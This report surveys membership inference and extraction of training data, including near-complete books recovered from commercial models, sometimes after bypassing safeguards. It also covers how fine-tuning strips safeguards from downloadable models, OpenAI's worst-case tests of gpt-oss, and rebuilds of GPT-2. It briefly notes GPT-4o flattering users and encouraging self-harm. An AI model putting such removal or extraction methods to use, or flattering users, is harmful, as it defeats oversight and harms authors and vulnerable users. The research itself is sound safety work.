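Earlier researchers had reported AUCs of about 0.8 with attacks that needed much less compute. Many of them didn't know exactly what was in a model's training data, so they used dates to guess. One popular test treated Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. But articles from different years mention different people and events, so an attack can tell the two groups apart by their content, without using any information about the model.

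*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how badly this can mislead. A simple classifier that looked only at which words an article contained, without access to any model, identified 94.7 per cent of the supposed members with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. That was far better than the best real attack on the same test.

Wang and colleagues built their own benchmark on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the training data, its order, and versions saved during training. The developers had shuffled the data, so texts from before and after any given step should be alike on average. The benchmark uses a version saved late in the first pass through the data, and counts texts it had already trained on as members and texts still to come as non-members. Classifiers without access to the model now scored between 0.490 and 0.505, which confirmed that the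 two groups no longer differed in any obvious way.

They then tried six published attacks on five models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion weights. The AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance. They lacked the resources to include LiRA, so these results don't contradict those of Hayes and colleagues. The two studies suggest that one pass of training leaves a trace, but that an attacker without reference models can hardly detect it.

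### One document, repeated documents and whole collections

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured that trace directly in a randomized experiment on OLMo 2 1B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published enough detail for others to repeat its training. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty. They then re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of the training and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. The institute's own run of that stage, which used the same data without the insertions, served as the control.

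When a document new to the model was inserted into the training data once, each of its tokens became about 2 per cent more probable, compared with the partner document that was left out. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85 per cent of pairs, but gains varied so much between documents that a single document's gain was weak evidence of whether it had been inserted. With the institute's run as the reference, the attack had an AUC of 0.767 and identified only 3.8 per cent of inserted documents at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

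As with query detectors, most alarms are false when the targets are rare. If 200 of 100,000 documents are in the training data, the attack catches about eight of them and wrongly flags almost 1,000 others. Results were generally poor, except on short posts from a question-and-answer site. An attacker who had similar posts from outside the training data, and set a separate threshold for such posts, could catch 52 per cent of those in the training data.

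A real attacker wouldn't have the perfect reference either. A reference run on the same data in a different order worked nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.745. But attacks that used only the published version from before this stage reached 0.603, and attacks without any reference stayed within 0.07 of chance. Publishing the training recipe and the data therefore makes membership inference easier.

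Documents that appeared several times were much easier to detect. The researchers tested this on scientific papers.

| Times the paper appeared | Average gain in log-probability per token | Members caught at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The gain was almost exactly proportional to the number of appearances. The detection rates for repeated papers are rough because each comes from only about 100 pairs.

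Collections were easier still to detect, because the variation between documents averages out. Pooling 20 members and comparing them with 20 non-members raised the AUC to 0.990. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the set. A newspaper could therefore learn whether a developer had trained on its archive, even when a patient could not learn whether the developer had used their record.

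However, the newspaper would need suitable articles that the developer had not used. Scientific papers that the researchers never inserted also became more predictable, by 0.042 per token, because the model had trained on similar papers. This effect is larger than the 0.023 that came from inserting the paper itself, so a careless comparison could falsely indicate that the model had trained on a particular document. Adding more documents doesn't remove this error.

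Later training weakens the trace but doesn't remove it. Documents inserted early in the stage kept at most about a fifth of their initial gain by the end. Training the model to be an assistant then preserved 89 per cent of the average effect.

### Fine-tuned models are more exposed

Fine-tuning repeats a small set of records several times, and the data is often more sensitive than web text. If the base model is open, the attacker also has a good reference model without having to train one.

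*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that tests whether a text was in a model's fine-tuning data. It uses only the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. If the text was in the data, the correct token is often more probable at these positions than it was in the base model, even though the fine-tuned model still ranks another token first. The attack adds up the increases in probability and divides them by the decreases. It needs one run through each model and no training.

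The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 passages, going through them three times. On encyclopaedia text the attack had an AUC of 0.98. On news articles it identified 82.6 per cent of the training passages at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. When they fine-tuned the same model on the same articles with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, detection fell to 1.5 per cent. LoRA gave less protection to Llama-2, a larger model with seven billion weights, where detection fell from 99.0 to 17.6 per cent. A hospital that fine-tuned an open model on patient letters and then published the fine-tuned model would be taking a much greater risk than the figures for web-scale training suggest.

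Someone who holds the weights can also use reinforcement learning to try to reconstruct suspected training data. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026), this approach beat attacks that only measure the model, at every stage of training.

### Getting text back out

Most of these attacks need the probabilities of individual tokens, which several commercial APIs no longer provide. Training-data extraction can work with text alone, and it is a more serious loss because the attacker may obtain something they didn't already have.

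Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. Memorisation means that the weights store a piece of training data in some form, and extraction means that the model reproduces it. Extraction proves memorisation if the passage is too long for the match to be a coincidence. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A failed attempt at extraction doesn't prove that the text is absent from the weights.

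In 2021, Carlini and others extracted verbatim training text from GPT-2. Ilić and colleagues say this work established memorisation as a concrete privacy risk. Two years later, Milad Nasr and others did the same with ChatGPT. They didn't know what OpenAI had trained it on, so they counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text in a large collection of likely training data. The longest was slightly over 4,000 characters, and neither study tried to recover a whole book.

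### Books in open-weight models

Researchers who hold the weights can calculate the chance of extracting a passage without waiting for the model to produce it. They give the model 50 tokens from a book and multiply the probabilities of the next 50:

p(passage) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token 50).

The result is usually tiny. Even if every token has a probability of 90 per cent, a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average of about 87 per cent per token.

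They checked this threshold on books that the models couldn't have trained on. In a novel published in 2025, after the Llama 3.1 models were trained, no passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations reached a probability of even one in a quadrillion. The threshold therefore seems strict and probably misses some memorised text.

The researchers ran this test on 14 models at short intervals throughout 200 books. They chose half of the books at random and selected the rest deliberately, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6 per cent of random passages from the wider collection of nearly 200,000 books, but the rate varied enormously between books.

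| Model | Share of the first *Harry Potter* novel in passages with a probability of at least 1% | The same for *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on both books. For most of the 200 books, less than 2 per cent of the text was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but the model had memorised *1984* almost completely.

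The amount extracted also depends on how much of the book the researchers supply. They could extract about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80 per cent with 800. This is strong evidence of what is in the weights, but it isn't a practical way to pirate a book, because writing the prompts requires already having the text.

The researchers needed no such help to extract *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the book's first few words and repeatedly fed its output back to it, removing the oldest text as they went. They got a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with differences mainly in spacing, capitals and spelling. They could make the process repeatable because they controlled how the model chose each token.

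Anyone who downloads the weights also gets the memorised text. Cooper and colleagues point out that if a court ruled that a model containing most of a novel was a copy of it, every download could count as distributing another copy.

### Books in commercial services

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried something similar on four services in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening passage and asked the model to continue, though they sometimes had to bypass safeguards. They then compared the output with the book and counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. The table gives the best single run for each model on the first *Harry Potter* novel.

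| Model | Share of the novel recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Even the 4 per cent from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words. That run ended when the model refused to continue after the first chapter. A more persistent procedure, which used more text from the books, recovered more, so the low figure is partly due to refusals and not just to how little the model had memorised.

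This novel was an extreme case. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered no more than 10 per cent of the text. They had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, so the results for a typical book would probably be lower. But they recovered more than 94 per cent of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of them in copyright. As a check, they tried a novel published at the end of July 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it, and failed to extract it.

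The figures are not a ranking of the four models, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each, and the amount recovered from Gemini changed considerably when they adjusted its settings. The models are also more than a year old. The researchers told the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of that period, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

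*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, published in March 2026, reports that fine-tuned versions of three frontier models could reproduce as much as 85 to 90 per cent of some copyrighted books. Cooper, who also worked on both of the book studies above, argues that this figure is invalid. It counts matching runs of as few as five words, pooled from roughly 100 times as much generated text as the book contains, so an ordinary phrase such as "two cups on the table" could match by chance. Cooper also objects that the prompts may have revealed some of the wording, and that the paper includes no test on books the models couldn't have known. Cooper does accept that the matches running to hundreds of words are genuine. Because of how the paper counts matches, its percentage can't be compared with the 95.8 per cent in the table.

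### Working backwards from the weights

An attacker who has the weights might try to infer the training data without generating any text. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this for fine-tuned models whose base version is also public. Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights gives the direction in which fine-tuning moved them. The attacker can then calculate the direction in which training on each document in a public collection would move the base weights, and look for a set of documents whose combined effect matches.

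Suppose fine-tuning changed a model's two weights by 3 and 2. Documents A and C would each push only the first weight by 1, and document B would push only the second by 1. Multiplying each push by the actual change in that weight gives A and C a score of 3 each and B a score of 2. But the two highest-scoring documents, A and C, would move only the first weight, while A and B together would move both, which is closer to what fine-tuning did. In the experiments, picking the documents with the highest individual scores did worse than picking at random, because the chosen documents were too alike.

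Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models on three classification tasks. They then used their method to choose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, had the fine-tuned models label them, and trained new models on the labeled passages.

| Task | Trained on random passages | Trained on passages chosen from the weights | Trained on the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news into 4 topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
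| Sorting encyclopaedia entries into 14 classes | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Judging film reviews | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The chosen passages were substitutes and included none of the original training text. The method therefore shows what kind of data would have a similar effect, which might help someone build a rival model but wouldn't expose a private document. The method did better as the researchers mixed more of the real data into the public collection, so an attacker might be able to pick out fine-tuning data that had leaked.

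Other experiments have tried to recover only the proportions of different kinds of text in the training data. *WARP* (2026) estimates the mix of subjects in a model's fine-tuning data from the released weights, and was more accurate than methods that test whether individual records were in the data. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) trains a second network to predict the mix of small language models' training data from their weights. A developer might regard that mix as a trade secret, but it reveals nothing about any one person.

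### Why both results can be true

Researchers can recover a whole novel from a commercial model, but can barely tell whether a typical document was in the training data. Much of this difference comes from how often the text is repeated. A typical web page may appear in training once, among billions of others, and changes the weights very slightly. Passages from a famous novel also appear in reviews, study guides and collections of quotations, as well as in any extra copies of the book. Cooper and colleagues found that models from different companies had memorised the same passages of *Beloved*, and confirmed that these were famous quotations with many copies online.

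Memorisation generally increases with model size as well as with repetition, and each new generation of Llama memorised more than the last. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4 to 6 per cent for two models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Training choices evidently affect memorisation, but researchers don't fully understand why a model memorises one text and not another.

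Membership inference tests whether training on a text made it more probable, while extraction requires the text to be probable in absolute terms. Banaei and colleagues found that eight appearances in the training data raised a paper's log-probability by 0.159 per token, which was enough to detect 79 per cent of the papers. Over a passage of 50 tokens, that multiplies the probability by e^(0.159 × 50), or nearly 3,000. But if each token started with a typical probability of 10 per cent, the passage started at 10⁻⁵⁰ and would rise only to about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷, far below the 0.1 per cent that counts as extractable. Even 32 appearances, the most they tried, would bring it only to about 10⁻³⁴.

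Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between a text's membership score and how easy it was to extract. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA had most confidently identified as members of one model's training data, 713 were members. Yet an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of extracting even the easiest of those 713.

Microsoft's Phi 4 could complete parts of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, even though its training data did not include whole copyrighted books. The parts were quotations from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which the model must have learned elsewhere. LiRA would be poor at detecting whether such a passage had come from one particular book, because reference models trained without that book would have learned the quotation too.

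The lack of correlation may not hold for every model. Hayes and colleagues tested only one model, which had 140 million weights and was trained on one pass through its data, and they found nothing in it that an attacker could practically extract. In a model 500 times larger, trained on many copies of some texts, the repetition might make those texts easier both to detect and to extract. Nobody has run LiRA on a model of that size, because it would require training dozens of similar models.

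## Experiments on making a downloadable model's safeguards last

The filters, monitoring and account bans that protect a hosted model run on the company's machines, so they don't come with a download. A developer can publish its filters along with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone can run the model without them. Published filters mainly help honest users avoid accidents.

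In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

Once someone downloads a model, the only safeguards left are those in its weights. Developers can train a model to suppress an ability it already has, or they can try to keep it from acquiring the ability.

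### Suppressed abilities and missing ones

Suppose two models both fail to explain how a dangerous virus spreads. One learned about the virus from thousands of papers and was later trained to refuse such questions. The other never saw the papers. They may look the same to a user, but the second takes more work to change, because further training has to teach it virology rather than just weaken a tendency to refuse.

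"Unlearning" techniques train a model, after the fact, to lose what it knows, but the effects have mostly not lasted. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, describes a case in which ten examples unrelated to the forbidden topic were enough. As in the early imitations of ChatGPT, fine-tuning seems to leave most of a model's knowledge as it was. Users can also remove a safeguard by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data.

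### Training against simulated tampering

In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and others introduced Tamper-Resistant Safeguards (TAR), a prominent attempt to make safeguards harder to remove. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack makes less progress. The researchers hoped that the effort needed to remove the safeguard would then be closer to that of training a new model.

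*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that in later tests by two other groups, TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly. It also made the models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison because it took a lot of compute and was easy to get wrong.

Other defences have a similar record. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but in the best result the group knows of from outside testers, a defence withstood several hundred steps. (A step is one update of the weights, usually based on a small batch of examples.) This is probably because developers train each defence against a narrow class of attacks, and an outsider can pick a different attack or just change settings such as the size of each step.

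### Leaving a topic out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with text on that biology and some without it.

To find that text, the researchers had another language model list key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on the subject. The strictest version of the filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training data. A gentler version, which they used only in the last stage of training, passed such documents to a small classifier that let harmless ones through. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training. The researchers replaced the removed documents with other text so that all the models trained on the same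 number of tokens.

The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge but aren't dangerous themselves. On the original question set, WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46 per cent, when guessing among four options should give 25. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model. In a version of the test that didn't show the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't measurably lower their scores on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

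The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 papers in two passes. The filtered models resisted for all 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training had withstood. The difference was even clearer when the fine-tuning data was harmless. Training on encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of forbidden topics, but taught the filtered models no dangerous biology.

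The attack took 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think the data would be harder to get than the computing power, because WMDP's questions and papers cost over $200,000 to put together. It is uncertain how much this would hinder an attacker, who could use a collection someone else has already published.

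Filtering doesn't help if the user supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the summary of a particular paper, and the filtered models answered them well when given the summaries. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but none of the combinations withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also gave it the summaries. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool adds little in such cases, because a person could do the search. That is plausible for a single fact. Nobody seems to have tested how well a large model with no training in a field can find and combine information from many sources, compared with one trained in that field.

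Filtering training data also seems to work against only some kinds of harm. Removing toxic text has not reliably produced models that resist being made toxic, perhaps because being rude takes no specialised knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding deliberately false biology papers to the training data. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores.

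### How much retraining undoes a filter

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested filtering with medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, which loses less useful text. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. Both effects grew with the size of the model. Filtering was also ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

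A filter with a large initial effect isn't necessarily hard to undo. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, counted how many tokens of medical text it took for a filtered model to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. For document filtering, it took between 100,000 and 130,000 tokens at all four model sizes they tried, from 113 million to about a billion weights.

They then added active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents the filter had removed. The table gives results for models with about a billion weights.

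| Safeguard | Medical tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Removing medical documents | 100,000 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning after training | 150,000 |
| Removing medical words and phrases | 230,000 |
| Removing documents, with suppression throughout training | 2,090,000 |

Suppression made the filter 20 times as hard to undo, compared with 3 times for the smallest model. The model also got worse at biology, though less so than at medicine. But even two million tokens is only 0.01 per cent of the model's training data, and Glarou and Jaggi call all these amounts small.

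It is also far less than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. The two experiments used different models, subjects and definitions of success. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their vocabulary and style, perhaps long before it learns enough facts to answer difficult questions. The 300 million figure is therefore a poor guide to how long a filter's effect will last by other measures.

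### The objection that resistance depends on the weights' scale

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues raised the more basic objection that models with identical behaviour may learn at different speeds. Different weights can produce the same behaviour, which is also why nobody can recover a network's exact weights from its answers.

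Suppose a model's output depends on the product of two weights, *u* and *v*. With both set to 1, the product is 1. With *u* = 10 and *v* = 0.1 it is also 1, so no user could tell the two versions apart. In ordinary training, each weight moves in proportion to its influence on the output. The influence of *v* is *u*, and the other way round, so one small step changes the product by an amount proportional to

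u² + v².

That is 2 for the first version and about 100 for the second, so the same training step moves the second version about 50 times as far. A developer could therefore know everything about a model's outputs, or about the information it contains, without knowing how quickly someone could retrain it.

Rosati and colleagues also prove that a model whose outputs contain no information about the right answers can still learn a task in one training step. Suppose the input *x* is either 1 or −1, the right answer is *x* itself, and the model outputs *a · x* with *a* = 0, so it always outputs zero. A single training step moves *a* from 0 to 1, and the model is then always right. It learns this quickly because the input is already in the form the task requires. A language model trained on no text about dangerous viruses might similarly have already picked up from ordinary biology most of what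 it needs to learn about them.

To test the idea, they took two of O'Brien and colleagues' models and rescaled some of the weights without changing the models' answers. The rescaling took one pass through those weights and no extra data. They then fine-tuned the models for 293 steps on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions and tested them on 100 others. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the last column, which gives the median.

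| Model | Correct on questions used for training | Correct on new questions | Steps to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling let the filtered model catch up on the training questions, and made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues say the original results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the particular way the weights express the model. In a much smaller model that had gone through unlearning, rescaling cut relearning from 280 steps to 25, though they ran this comparison only once.

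The experiment on the filtered models doesn't support such a broad conclusion. On new questions, the rescaled filtered model still trailed the unfiltered one by 6 points, though with so few questions and runs the gap could be due to chance. The questions came from the full set, including those that O'Brien and colleagues had dropped because a model can guess the answers. A model that learned only to pick the longest option would score about 46 per cent, so several of the scores on new questions may reflect little knowledge of biology. Rosati and colleagues also sped up only the filtered model. An attacker could speed up either one, so the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each. Finally, training for 293 steps on quiz questions is a different and much shorter attack than training for 10,000 steps on scientific papers.

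Later in the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit the finding to these runs and say that filtering can still be useful. They make a stronger theoretical claim, that removing information can't by itself guarantee that relearning will be slow. Tests of resistance should therefore let the attacker choose both the scale of the weights and the size of the training steps.

O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply by early December 2026. Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, which came out a month after the objection, answers part of it. They used whichever step size and schedule undid each safeguard fastest, and suppression still lasted 20 times as long as filtering alone. But they didn't try rescaling. Repeating the 10,000-step attack on both the filtered and the unfiltered model, with the best scale for each, would answer the objection directly.

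### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can also assume that its safeguards will fail and measure what the model could do without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

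The altered version almost never refused, and it lost no general ability. One test asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version that OpenAI meant to publish scored zero because it refused to answer, so testing that version alone would not have shown what the model knew. The altered version scored above OpenAI's benchmark for human experts, which was about 20 per cent.

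Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was about level with o3 on tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, and 3 to 5 points ahead of an open-weight DeepSeek model. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

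Training the model for hacking barely improved its performance. The altered model scored below o3 on security puzzles, and neither model could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would risk being noticed on a live system.

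OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned the competing models, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release.

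The tests also suggest that a developer can't assume a data filter works without measuring its effect. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had trained on the full amount. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a model's exposure to a subject is very different from removing nearly all of it.

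Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release.

### What a test says about a model that stays public

gpt-oss's refusals failed completely, and OpenAI released the model anyway because it didn't seem dangerous enough without them. That reasoning works only while open-weight models remain below the danger level. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small ones might reach High if progress continued. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them grows with size, so larger models depend more on safeguards that last.

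When a safeguard passes a test, the developer learns that one set of attackers, with a certain budget and the methods of the time, failed to break it. The weights then stay the same for years while attacks get easier. Attackers may get cheaper chips, a dataset someone else assembled, better search tools to supply what a filter removed, or a method nobody had thought of at the time of the test. Only one attacker has to succeed, because altered models can be shared and downloading one takes no skill.

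A failed test is more conclusive, since nobody can strengthen the copies already downloaded. But it measures how hard a safeguard is to remove, and the harm that follows from removing it may be small. A model that has relearned the answers to questions about published virology is still far from being able to help someone produce a weapon. A safeguard that takes $100 and a day's work to remove may also deter a casual user, though it would hardly slow down a state.

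Comparisons with other models go out of date too. Wallace and colleagues warn that each release in a series can add very little to what is already available, while the series as a whole raises open models to a dangerous level. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, set the limit lower than for a hosted model, and consider releasing in stages. Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. It let selected security partners test the model first, then opened the API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

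## Cases in which others recreated a model

A developer that never publishes its weights can keep its safeguards in place, but someone else may build a comparable model and publish it. The best-documented case is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019 and at first declined to release in full. Several people tried to rebuild it and wrote about their methods, including one whose model was much worse than the original.

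### What a rebuilder needs

A rebuilder needs data, a method, computing power and the skill to make them work together. Computing power is the easiest to estimate. When a network predicts a token during training, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight. The total is therefore

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

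where "parameters" is another word for weights.

The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text, which is about 10 billion tokens if a token averages four characters. One pass through that text takes 6 × 1.5 billion × 10 billion, or 9 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, retrained several sizes of GPT-2 in 2024, and his runs can be used to check the formula. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) reports that training the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens took 90 minutes on eight A100 chips. The formula gives 7.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, so each chip performed about 172 trillion a second. That is 55 per cent of the A100's advertised maximum of 312 trillion, a believable speed for a well-written program.

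Karpathy then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version in 24 hours on one machine with eight of the newer H100 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* gives the machine's rental price as $28 an hour. An H100's advertised maximum is about 989 trillion operations a second. Running at 40 to 55 per cent of that speed, the eight chips could perform 2.7 to 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations in a day, enough to train the model on 30 to 42 billion tokens. That is three or four times the text in OpenAI's dataset, so the reported time and price are consistent with a full training run.

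The formula covers one successful run but leaves out the cost of collecting data and of failed runs. The people who first rebuilt GPT-2 used far more computing on extra runs than on the one they published.

### GPT-2 and the students who rebuilt it

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published a technical paper and a version about 8 per cent of the full size, but withheld the dataset, training code and larger weights. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) acknowledges that some researchers could reproduce the results. The company believed withholding the model would limit which organisations could do so at first and give researchers more time to discuss the consequences. In May it adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time while selected research partners studied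 the full model.

In June 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced a replica of the full GPT-2 model and promised to publish it on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. Leahy had never worked with this type of network. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) describes about 200 hours of work and €600 to €800 of spending, with Google providing the computing power for the main training run for free.

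OpenAI then helped Leahy measure the replica properly. The table compares the two models' perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's replica |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia articles (WikiText-2) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| Last words of passages from novels (LAMBADA) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
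| News (Penn Treebank) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI. *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* (Leahy, 2019) attributes the poor scores to differences in the training set-up. OpenAI's paper had left out some settings, such as how the size of the training steps changes over time, so Leahy had to guess them. Leahy also used different training text and a training algorithm that needed less memory than OpenAI's. The resulting model was probably weaker at writing than even the smallest GPT-2.

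Leahy thought the faults would be easy to fix but decided not to publish. The policy researcher Toby Shevlane interviewed Leahy and other people involved for a doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. According to Shevlane, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed Leahy's mind. The researcher expected little direct harm from GPT-2 but argued that if people respected OpenAI's caution now, developers would find it easier to be cautious with more dangerous models later.

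On 20 August, OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, about half the full size. OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size replication. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had been master's students at Brown University, published a full-size version.

Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, had to recreate OpenAI's dataset from a short description. OpenAI had collected web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had voted for. The researchers took links with more than three votes from a public archive of Reddit posts. They extracted the text, kept only English, and removed near-duplicates and anything shorter than 128 tokens. They also removed Wikipedia, because many tests of language models draw on it. Documents in a sample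 that OpenAI released later ranged from 40 to 1,024 tokens, so the two datasets differed in document length as well as in the pages they covered.

Gokaslan and Cohen adapted the code of Grover, a similar model that the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built that spring. Grover's developers had also withheld their largest model at first, but they published the training code, and the two students hardly changed its settings. Neither student had worked on language models before. The published code is probably a large part of why they succeeded where Leahy had not, since both projects had free computing from Google and similar data.

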